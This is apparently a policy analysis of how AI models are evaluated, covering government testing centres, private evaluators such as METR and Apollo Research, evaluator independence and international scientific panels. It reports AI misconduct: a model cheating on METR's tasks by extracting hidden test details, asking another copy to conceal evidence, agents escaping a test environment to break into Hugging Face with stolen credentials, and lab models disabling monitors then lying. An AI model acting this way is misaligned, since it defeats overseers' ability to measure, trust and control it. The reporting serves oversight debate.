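Britain's NCSC acted on the finding almost at once, and by December 2 it was telling organizations to reassess how well they could withstand an attack (Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The NCSC used the result despite the error, probably because the two agencies had worked together on the ranges and the advice made sense even if the true success rate was lower.

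Britain has an easier political position. Nearly all the models that UK AISI tests come from American or Chinese companies, so a bad result rarely hurts a British firm or embarrasses a British minister. Nobody yet knows how freely the institute would publish if the government's economic plans depended on a single British developer.

### Money, staff and influence

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July 2026, put UK AISI's funding at almost six times the American center's, while the Associated Press put it at about eight times. The estimates differ mostly because they count American funding differently. The Associated Press used the center's yearly allocation of $10 million. Transformer added half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, which the center is spending over two years, for a total of about $15 million. Both estimates imply a British budget of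 between $80 million (eight times $10 million) and $90 million (six times $15 million). The Associated Press's ratio is better for judging long-term support, because the loan will run out.

UK AISI also has more than three times as many staff as the American center, which probably explains part of the difference in what they find. According to Transformer, OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses discovered by UK AISI and none by the American center. This is a rough measure, since companies choose what to list. OpenAI has credited its work with the American center for revealing two new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems, CyberScoop reported. OpenAI's engineers had thought the flaws were useless to attackers until researchers combined them with a known technique, which could have let an attacker take over a user's session.

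Inside government, the two centers differ more in their relationships. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and the interim director appointed in September 2025 had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency. These ties complicate the worry about CAISI's closeness to the White House, because the British center is at least as close to its head of government and still publishes unwelcome findings. But the British ties are public, and outsiders can compare the center's reports with ministers' claims. CAISI's reported arrangement with the White House is informal and came after the center had stopped releasing its assessments of American models.

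### The decisions on Anthropic's models

When the government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, the American center had the right expertise and was part of the department that issued the order. Transformer reported that Fall received a briefing on what the models could do, and that his office seems to have tested the model days before it went offline. But the results apparently had little effect on the decision, which came out of a struggle among people with access to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, the former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders.

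Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Wiles did not usually deal with AI policy, but she had listened to Bessent's concerns about what Mythos could do to the financial sector, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). The possible harm to banks is partly a technical question that the center could have helped to answer, but the most influential officials seem to have relied mostly on one another.

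Much of this account rests on unnamed sources and other outlets' reporting. Transformer also had a reason to stress the center's weakness, since its article argues for a stronger center. The tests may have mattered more at the end of the dispute, when the center's approval of Anthropic's safeguards may have made it easier for officials to back down.

More money would not have solved this problem, because the center had already done the tests. No federal official had to read the results or explain a decision that went against them. UK AISI has no legal right to require this either, so a center can get by without one if officials are used to listening to it. But influence based on that habit is fragile, because it can disappear with a change of adviser.

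### Bills to change the center

No law defines the American center's current responsibilities, so an administration can rename it, change its mission or move its work elsewhere without asking Congress. Two proposals would change this. Their status below is as of mid-July 2026, according to Transformer.

The AI Security and Innovation Act would write the center and its current work into law and raise its funding to $20 million. Some lawmakers wanted to authorize much more, but a House rule kept them from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. The bill also calls for a study of whether the center should move from NIST to another Commerce office or become a separate agency within the department, and whether it needs more money and authority. The House Science Committee took up the bill in the last week of June, and it had not become law by mid-July.

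The Great American AI Act is a broader draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would authorize $100 million for the center, slightly more than UK AISI's budget, and move it out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. The center would also license and oversee private auditors of AI developers. By mid-July nobody had introduced the draft. Most Democrats opposed how broadly it would override state AI laws, which left it almost no chance of passing in the current Congress. Its sponsors were trying to pass parts of it separately.

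Establishing the center by statute would make it harder for an administration to abolish it quietly, and the stability might help with hiring. But OTA was also established by statute, and Congress closed it by withholding funding. A statute would restore the missing assessments only if it gave the center the right to publish them. More funding could improve the tests, but people outside the government might still be unable to see them.

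Some lawmakers have discussed moving the center to the Department of Energy, War or State, because the Commerce Department's main mission, economic growth, might conflict with safety. The Energy Department has supercomputers and experience with national security research. The War Department has military expertise, but moving the center there would probably increase secrecy and would give foreign governments even more reason to doubt its reports on Chinese models. The power to license auditors could also make companies less willing to hand over their models voluntarily.

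## Private evaluators and their dependence on AI companies

AI companies also let private organizations test their models. No minister can stop these evaluators from publishing, but the companies they examine often can.

METR, the best-known private evaluator, is a nonprofit that studies whether the developers of advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. Apollo Research specializes in testing whether models scheme against the people in charge of them. In January 2026, it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a business with a stated social purpose.

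### What an evaluator gets to see

A company that lets an evaluator test an unreleased model usually provides access over the internet, much as it does for paying customers. It may also provide a version without safeguards, share the model's unedited reasoning and answer written questions. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on models. Twelve came from partnerships with developers, and the other three covered the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek and Qwen.

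This work has no standard length. METR's *Updates* describes two projects in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which testers spent three weeks attacking the systems each company uses to watch its AI agents. The testers found new weaknesses in both projects.

Apollo Research starts every new project at its strictest level of secrecy, and staff must justify relaxing it. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) explains this mainly as a way to keep dangerous findings from spreading. The rule presumably also suits clients with trade secrets.

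### The evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26, 2026. OpenAI had given METR the finished model, a version without guardrails, the model's raw reasoning, a setup guide, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk (METR, 2026).

METR gave the model its standard set of software tasks. METR uses the results to estimate a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes in half of its attempts. It measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person.

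The model kept cheating. On one task it used its draft submissions to extract information about the hidden tests that would decide its grade. On another it dug out hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup, and the estimate depended heavily on how METR counted these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
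|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. Because its own test had failed, METR had to rely on the long-term trend in AI and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI, the company it was examining, had supplied.

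METR also found it reassuring that the model misbehaved so openly, because a company that catches and reports this would probably notice worse behavior. But the incidents OpenAI shared included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. METR warned that if a successor seemed better behaved, it might only have learned to hide its misbehavior, and that nobody could rule this out without deep access to the company's internal systems.

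OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's evaluation report before publication. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information, and it said it had not changed any conclusion because of their review. However, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on nonpublic information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". This disclosure helps readers judge the report, but they cannot know whether OpenAI would have approved a more alarming one.

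### Reports that companies could not veto

METR had obtained better terms for a pilot project earlier in the year. From mid-February to mid-March, it examined whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one but could not make it very hard to stop. The companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

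But until a company approved the use of its nonpublic information, it could have left the pilot without the public finding out. METR also acknowledged that its need for good relationships with companies had affected its judgment. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

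A government deciding which developer to watch most closely would want comparisons between developers, which METR has been reluctant to provide. A ranking would have pleased the company at the top and annoyed the other three. METR's reluctance fits the prediction from Guston's theory that several developers amount to one principal.

METR has also published conclusions that a company would not have chosen. In May 2026, it reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little catastrophic risk from automating research, and wrote that Anthropic's report did not adequately support that conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic kept working with METR anyway, and in October it began giving a METR team "employee-like access" (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). In November, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models had been low, but found it plausible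 that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold (METR, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

The same month, METR published its most deeply embedded assessment so far, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29 and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Even then, they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

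Anthropic could redact anything not already public from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers. METR had secured the right to disclose that this evidence was redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Access to the redacted evidence made METR's judgment better informed, but others will find that judgment harder to check because they cannot see the evidence.

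### Money, secrets and staff

METR and Apollo Research have opposite rules on payment from AI companies. METR is funded by donations and takes no money from these companies. It also refuses donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies, but it accepts "significant" free use of companies' models. In the six months to August 2026 it secured commitments of about $71 million, so it could probably afford to pay for much of that use if a company stopped providing it for free.

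Apollo Research generally charges the organizations it works for a fair market price. It refuses any payment that depends on an evaluation's result, and any grants or investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in a company must stay out of that company's evaluation. Apollo argues that evaluators should be paid for their work, as examiners in established industries are, so that the field can grow without relying on a few donors. But a client who dislikes a report can still hire a different evaluator next time, even if the fee didn't depend on the findings.

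Under Anthropic's criteria, which go further than Apollo's, evaluators should not hold equity in the company they examine or depend on it financially or operationally. But Anthropic decides who meets this standard. Its other evaluators include Accenture, a consulting firm that also helps businesses adopt Anthropic's models.

AI companies probably have more influence over METR through access to their models than through money, because METR can replace a donor who leaves, but only OpenAI can provide an unreleased OpenAI model.

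Confidentiality affects what evaluators say even outside their reports. METR (2026) tells its staff to use only public information when commenting on AI developers. It also asks them not to say, outside official communications, that no company is close to having a particular ability, because the remark could reveal what METR has seen. Companies would share much less without such rules. But if a senator asked METR which company was the most careless, some of the people best able to judge would give a very guarded answer.

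Evaluators and developers also hire from the same small group of people. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI. He later joined the US government's AI testing center. Former employees know where a company's problems are likely to be, but an evaluator who hopes to work for the company soon has a reason to be lenient.

Shared funders create less obvious ties. METR has received grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic. UK AISI is both a partner of METR and one of its donors, so if the two agree about a model, their assessments are not fully independent. There is no sign that either funder has changed a finding, and METR's criticism of Anthropic is evidence against the idea that Tallinn's investment protects the company.

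### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

Failing to disclose a funder hurt Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, in January 2025. Epoch had announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult unpublished mathematics problems, in November 2024 without revealing that OpenAI was paying for it. On December 20, OpenAI presented its model o3, which had scored 25.2% on the benchmark, up from a previous best of 2.0%, according to The Decoder. Epoch's paper acknowledged OpenAI's support only after that presentation.

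A contractor for Epoch then complained in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the internet forum LessWrong, that the more than 60 mathematicians who had written the problems had not known about the funding either.

According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch was still finalizing and for which OpenAI would get only the questions. The public did not know about OpenAI's role because Epoch needed the company's permission to disclose it. Epoch had asked before the November announcement and got permission shortly before OpenAI presented o3. But the contract had always allowed Epoch to tell the contributing mathematicians that an AI company was the sponsor, so Epoch was responsible for failing to inform them.

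Fortune (2025) reported that Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologized. He said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. According to The Decoder, Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he believed OpenAI's score but that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested o3 on the withheld problems. Nobody showed that OpenAI had broken its promise. A developer could still benefit from the answers without training on them, for example by using them to choose between versions of a model.

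Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly from the start. It kept the funding, and OpenAI commissioned a further, harder set of problems. Disclosure lets readers decide how far to trust a score. The 50 withheld solutions offer better protection because they let Epoch check a score without anyone having to trust OpenAI.

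### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also need company employees who will talk to them. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

On October 9 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press article, gives both sides. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details.

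The three dismissed researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said he was told he had been dismissed for how he communicated with METR, and he said that talking to METR was his job. The researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups said that Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, and had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. The researchers feared that the company's messages about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement about safety. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to allow outside safety monitors inside the company.

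Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak may have been authorized to talk to METR and still have told it something he was not supposed to share, or OpenAI may have used a minor breach to get rid of critics. Outsiders cannot tell without knowing what he told METR. OpenAI did not end all its work with METR. METR published its study of the company's monitoring systems on October 22, although the testing may have preceded the dismissals.

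Whoever is right, other employees now have a reason to let lawyers answer an evaluator's questions. Written rules could reduce this problem if they specified which employees may speak to the evaluator and what they may share, and protected anyone who followed them. They would also help a company show that a dismissal was justified.

### When the examined pay the examiner

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) offers unusually direct evidence on whether independence changes auditors' findings. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire outside auditors to measure their pollution, and the plants chose and paid the auditors. The researchers worked with the state's regulator to test a different system, dividing 473 plants at random into two groups. One group kept the old arrangement. In the other,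 the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and a separate team measured some of the pollution again. In the second year, these auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, when 59% actually did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. The plants they audited also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because the plants could no longer count on a favorable report.

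The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from payment alone. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) comes closer to isolating the effect of payment. In the early 1970s, Moody's charged bond issuers for its ratings, while Standard & Poor's charged investors and gave lower ratings to the same bonds. After Standard & Poor's began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. This was not a randomized experiment, but it suggests that payment can influence a rating even when the rating agency has a reputation to protect.

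These results support METR's refusal of company money more than Apollo's market-rate fees. But METR mainly examines companies that have agreed to let it in, whereas Gujarat's plants had to be audited. Pollution readings are also much easier to check, because an inspector can return to the same chimney and measure again. Two honest evaluators could have reported time horizons of 11 hours and 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, so a second test would not necessarily reveal whether an evaluator was biased.

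### Clearinghouse, license or annual audit

The proposal closest to the Gujarat experiment is the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, published in September 2026. It calls for a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from AI companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. Companies would still pay, but they could no longer reward a lenient auditor with more work.

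The opt-in is a weakness because a company that expects a bad result can stay out. According to the proposal, recent Supreme Court decisions have left federal agencies more exposed to partisan influence, yet its clearinghouse would oversee auditors on the government's behalf. An administration in a dispute with a developer, as the Trump administration was with Anthropic, might try to influence which auditors get accredited or which one audits that developer.

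The draft Great American AI Act would require covered developers to have an auditor licensed by the American testing center, but would not require them to follow the auditor's recommendations, Transformer reported. An auditor can still influence a company that ignores its advice if Congress or the public can read that advice, so publication rules would matter a great deal. Licensing would also give the Commerce Department power over private evaluators at a time when the department's own testing center has stopped publishing assessments of American models.

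An Illinois law will require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A legal duty makes it harder for a company to end an examination by withdrawing its cooperation. But yearly audits are too infrequent to keep up with individual models, so they would be better suited to checking a company's general practices.

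Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in her own name, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing", an objection that applies to all three plans. Companies do not yet make standardized claims about safety that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and no settled methods exist for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. An auditor asked to certify that a model is safe would therefore have to rely largely on personal judgment.

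Cotra's objection is strong against certificates of safety but much weaker against audits of simpler facts, such as whether a company ran the tests it promised and disclosed every serious incident its monitors recorded. In June, METR knew about incidents inside OpenAI because OpenAI had chosen to share them. An auditor with a legal right to the monitoring records could find incidents that a company had not shared.

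## International scientific panels on AI

Most governments have no AI testing center of their own, so they have to rely on officials in a few other countries or on private evaluators that need the goodwill of AI companies. They can also draw on two international groups, the UN's scientific panel on AI and the experts who write the International AI Safety Report. Members of both groups read existing research and summarize it for governments, some of which are rivals. They do not test models, unlike the testing centers and their international network.

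### How the UN chose its panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The idea came from an advisory body to the UN Secretary-General, which concluded that international discussions of AI needed a common factual basis (Minkara, 2026). The founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (UN General Assembly, 2025), gives the panel 40 members, who serve for three years as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. They must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year and may add shorter briefs. Military AI is outside their mandate.

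The Secretary-General held an open call and recommended 40 people to the Assembly. He chose them from more than 2,600 candidates, according to the Inquirer. He had to weigh expertise, region and gender, and give "due consideration" to people whom governments had nominated. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve.

Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. But the resolution doesn't specify which interests are disqualifying, or require the UN to publish the disclosures. It does require donors' voluntary contributions to be public. The panel's first report thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund.

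The Assembly may reconsider the panel's mandate in the session that begins in September 2027, before the first members' terms end in February 2029. Members who want the panel to continue therefore have some reason to avoid offending too many governments, even though no government can dismiss them individually.

### The American objection

When the list of members reached the Assembly in February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote. The Assembly approved the list 117 to 2, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against it. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 of the 193 member states did not vote. Russia, China and America's European allies voted in favor.

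The American representative registered a "strong objection" to the panel "as currently constituted", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She called the panel and the annual UN dialogue on AI governance a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid "rather than attempt to regulate or stifle the development" of new technologies. The Inquirer reported that an American diplomat also complained that the selection was "nontransparent". At an AI summit in Delhi the same month, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI", as quoted in The Daily Tribune's *AI summit statement delayed to ‘maximise’ signatories*.

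The panel cannot regulate anything. The charge of regulation fits the dialogue better, because governments discuss rules there and the panel presents its report to them. The complaint about selection has more substance. The resolution lists criteria but doesn't require the Secretary-General to explain why one candidate was chosen over another. Both complaints were about the panel's legitimacy rather than its work, because it had not yet written anything.

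The American position had also hardened since the founding resolution, which the United States had allowed the Assembly to adopt without a vote. American diplomats could have forced one. They did so that same morning on another resolution, about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, and the United States was the only country to oppose it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

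Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee, who, it said, helped manage a leading state-owned bank. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not reject one person. Britain voted in favor but urged the members to agree on and publish rules for writing reports, using evidence and managing differences of opinion. The panel's first report mentions a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online but gives no rule for settling disagreements.

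### The International AI Safety Report

The other project began at Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where governments agreed to support a scientific report on advanced AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio became its chair, and his team published an interim version in May 2024 and the first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the following January. The British government commissioned the report, and UK AISI provides most of its secretariat.

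The second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), came out in February 2026. A team of more than 30 people wrote it. Outside specialists read the early drafts, and then a full draft went to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups and an advisory panel nominated by governments. The companies included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The writers decided which comments to accept. The panel gave "technical feedback only" and had no veto, and Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the text.

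Thirty countries nominated advisers for the first edition, as did the European Union, the UN and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The American adviser came from the Commerce Department, and China also nominated one. The list for the second edition has the same countries except the United States. An interim update from November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), still put the number of countries at 30, so the United States probably left in the last few weeks before the second edition was published. Bengio said that the US government had commented on earlier drafts but declined to endorse the final version. It is unclear whether it disliked the contents or was withdrawing from international projects in general.

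Losing the United States as a backer was embarrassing, since most of the leading developers are American. But a government's backing had never involved much more than nominating someone to comment. Both editions carry a disclaimer that they do not represent the views of the governments that supported them. The second edition still lists the leading American developers among its reviewers.

In the first edition, the contributors said that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". The writers describe the competing positions and cite research for each, but they usually attribute them to "some experts" and "others" without counting or naming those experts in the text. Readers can learn what the positions are, but not how many experts hold each one.

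### What the two groups wrote about losing control

Loss of control is probably the most divisive subject that both groups cover. Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, for the work behind modern AI. Bengio and Hinton have warned that AI could threaten human existence, while LeCun called such worries "complete B.S."

| | Safety Report, February 2026 | UN panel, July 2026 |
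|---|---|---|
| Definition | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible | None |
| Present danger | Current systems "lack the capabilities to pose such risks" | The risk "grows significantly" as AI agents gain autonomy, and current oversight cannot manage it adequately |
| Expert disagreement | Some consider it implausible; others think human extinction is possible | Not mentioned |
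| Named as a gap in the evidence | Yes | No |

Bengio and colleagues devote eight pages and more than 60 references to the risk of humans losing control of AI. For this to happen, they write, an AI system would need abilities that could undermine human control, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a setting that gave it the opportunity, such as access to a power grid. Skeptics can therefore say which of the three conditions they doubt. In one experiment they describe, researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs", and the models disabled a simulated monitoring system and then made false statements about what they had done. But Bengio and colleagues add that models that behave like this in the laboratory typically fail in basic ways or get caught.

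The preliminary report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) makes stronger claims with weaker support. Its main passage on loss of control cites no sources. Elsewhere, the panel writes that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems "remain underdeveloped", and cites a 2015 theoretical paper by Nate Soares and colleagues. A paper from 2015 can't show which methods exist in 2026, though the statement may well be true. The panel relies on a 2024 survey of AI deception by Peter Park and colleagues for its claim that models have lied and cheated to avoid being shut down.

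The panel also writes that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will not violate instructions. This is correct but of little use to an official, because it is also true of a system that fails only once in a million attempts.

The five months between the two reports could justify some of the difference, because the Safety Report covers research published before December 2025 and AI agents improved quickly after that. But if new evidence had persuaded the UN panel, we would expect the panel to cite it.

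Haste is a better explanation. The panel first met in March and published on July 1, and it had to cover farming, health care, human rights and child safety as well. Its report has 386 references, while the Safety Report has 1,451, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A mismatch between the report's summary and its body also suggests haste. The summary states that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, while the body gives roughly 60%, for the United States only, compared with 1940.

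The panel handled jobs more carefully in other respects. It reported both a relative fall of about 15% in employment among young American workers in occupations exposed to AI and Danish data that show almost no effect. It also reported economic forecasts that differ by a factor of ten, explained some of the assumptions behind them, and listed the effect on jobs among the questions it could not yet answer with confidence. The panel's mandate requires it to report scientific disputes, and its treatment of jobs shows that it could do so, which makes its silence about the dispute over loss of control harder to excuse.

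### Yoshua Bengio's two roles

Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. At least four other UN panel members had advised on the Safety Report or helped write it. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN official who coordinates the panel's secretariat, was the UN's adviser on the report's first edition.

This overlap has made the two projects more coherent. Both use the term "evidence dilemma" for the problem that governments may have to act before the evidence is clear. Bengio and colleagues dropped bias, privacy, copyright and the environment from the second edition and concentrated on risks from the most capable systems, partly so that their work would complement the UN panel's.

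But the overlap also makes agreement between the reports less informative. The UN panel cites the 2026 Safety Report at least seven times. A minister who finds the same warning in both might reasonably think two groups reached it independently, when one partly took it from the other.

Critics could also say that one side of a scientific dispute is running both projects. Bengio publicly argues for an international agreement on AI, though he told Transformer that he was speaking as a researcher and not as the report's chair. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build AI that makes predictions but does not act on its own, and the Safety Report lists that approach among potentially promising research. When the UN panel published its report, he said in a UN press release that science could not guarantee that AI "will not cause catastrophic harm". Ressa, his co-chair, comes from a different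 profession but expressed a similar view in public, saying that the risks, including those "to our species", were too high.

The Safety Report gives skeptics more room than the UN report does, even though Bengio has the final say over the Safety Report and is one of 40 members of the UN panel. The Safety Report's contributors include Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who are known for arguing that AI is a "normal technology" that will change society gradually. This is evidence against the simplest version of this charge, because if Bengio's opinions determined what his teams wrote, the Safety Report should be the more alarming of the two.

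Bengio could also influence the reports more subtly, since a chair helps decide which subjects get a chapter. A report devoted to emerging risks will leave readers thinking about those risks, however fairly it treats each one. Many people will also judge the reports by their most famous author without reading them. An official who already thinks Bengio is an alarmist can easily justify ignoring both reports, which would be harder if they had different chairs.

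### How governments approve climate summaries

The UN created its AI panel as a counterpart to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), but did not copy the IPCC's best-known procedure, in which governments approve a summary line by line. IPCC scientists spend years writing and revising a long report, then draft a short summary for policymakers. Government delegates meet with the scientists for about a week to go through the summary, and every sentence needs consensus. The scientists can refuse a change that contradicts the underlying chapters, which governments accept as a whole.

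A 2014 summary on how to reduce emissions provides the clearest evidence of what government approval can remove. Delegates meeting in Berlin took out figures that showed emissions for countries grouped by income, because the groupings could affect who would have to pay for cuts. The economist Robert Stavins, who had helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, wrote afterwards that governments would approve the section based on his chapter only if the authors deleted almost 75% of its text. He suggested calling the result a summary *by* policymakers rather than for them. The figures and explanations remained in the full report, which far fewer people read.

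Stavins was describing the section he knew best, on the subject that governments were about to negotiate, so his experience was probably worse than average. Katharine Mach and colleagues compared successive drafts of IPCC summaries in a 2016 paper and found that revision and approval often made the text longer, as governments asked for explanations and examples. Chris Field, a co-author, had co-chaired an IPCC working group and had some interest in defending the process. The two accounts are still compatible, since delegates may improve most of a summary and remove the substance from the few paragraphs that could cost their countries money.

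In return, the IPCC gets a text that governments find hard to disown. A delegate at a climate negotiation who disputes a sentence in the summary is disputing something their own government agreed to. This probably matters most between countries that distrust each other's scientists, since each country had a chance to object.

The protection has limits. In October 2018, governments approved the summary of an IPCC report on 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to let a UN climate conference "welcome" the report. In January 2026, the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave the IPCC, after taking part in its approvals for more than three decades. Approval can commit the officials who took part, but it does much less to bind a later government that wants a different climate policy.

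### Would approval suit AI?

Government approval of an IPCC summary is faster than its reputation suggests. Governments receive the final draft several weeks before the approval meeting, which lasts about a week. The IPCC's latest full assessment took from 2015 to 2023 mainly because of the writing and review. If the UN's AI panel added two months of government approval to an annual report, the report would be somewhat more out of date but still useful on questions whose answers change slowly, such as which countries lack the computing power to develop AI.

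Two months would be too long for news about particular models. Bengio's team finished writing the first Safety Report on December 5, 2024. Before it came out in January, OpenAI announced record test scores for its o3 model. Bengio added a note that described the results, admitted that he had thought one of them was out of reach until recently, and told readers to read the report's risk assessments with this in mind. He could do this because he was in charge. With line-by-line approval, 30 governments would have had to agree on the note before it could be included.

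Even without an approval process, an annual report is too slow. That October the team began publishing shorter updates. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the field was moving "far too fast for a single annual report". The second edition also needed updating within months. Its assessment in February 2026 was that agents could not yet operate on their own for long periods. In July, OpenAI revealed that its escaped agents had broken into Hugging Face. People regained control, so this was not loss of control as the report defines it, but a minister who had read only the February edition would have been unprepared.

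Approval would also put at risk the findings that make the UN report worth reading. The panel wrote that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI computing clusters, and China 15%. It also cited research in 37 countries which found that language models rate countries more favorably if their governments control the media more tightly. American delegates might want to soften the first finding, and Chinese or Russian delegates the second. Under a consensus rule, each delegation could block the sentence it disliked, or get it removed by agreeing to drop one that another delegation disliked.

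The language governments negotiate on AI can change substantially within a few years. The statement from the Bletchley summit in 2023 used the words "risk" and "safety" repeatedly, but the declaration from the Delhi summit in February 2026 contained neither, according to CEPA, a think tank. The United States signed the Delhi declaration, Brookings reported, in the same month that it voted against the UN panel. These were political statements, whereas delegates in an approval session would have to keep the summary consistent with the scientists' chapters. But the comparison suggests that an approved summary of AI research would depend partly on what governments wanted that year.

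This trade-off looks worst in the case of the United States. If it stayed away, government approval would slow the panel and make its findings less clear without winning over the country with the most important AI developers. If it took part, it would gain a veto over a panel that it thinks should not exist. Approval might matter more to China and to developing countries, which have asked for a bigger role, but most of them supported the panel without it.

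An easier way to win trust would be to report disagreement more precisely. The UN panel describes its report as a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse in full. That wording let 40 people from very different countries publish within months, but readers can't tell who objected to what. Under IPCC rules, a government that disagrees can have its view recorded on request. The UN panel could do something similar for its scientists by publishing short signed dissents, or by stating how many members accept each main finding.

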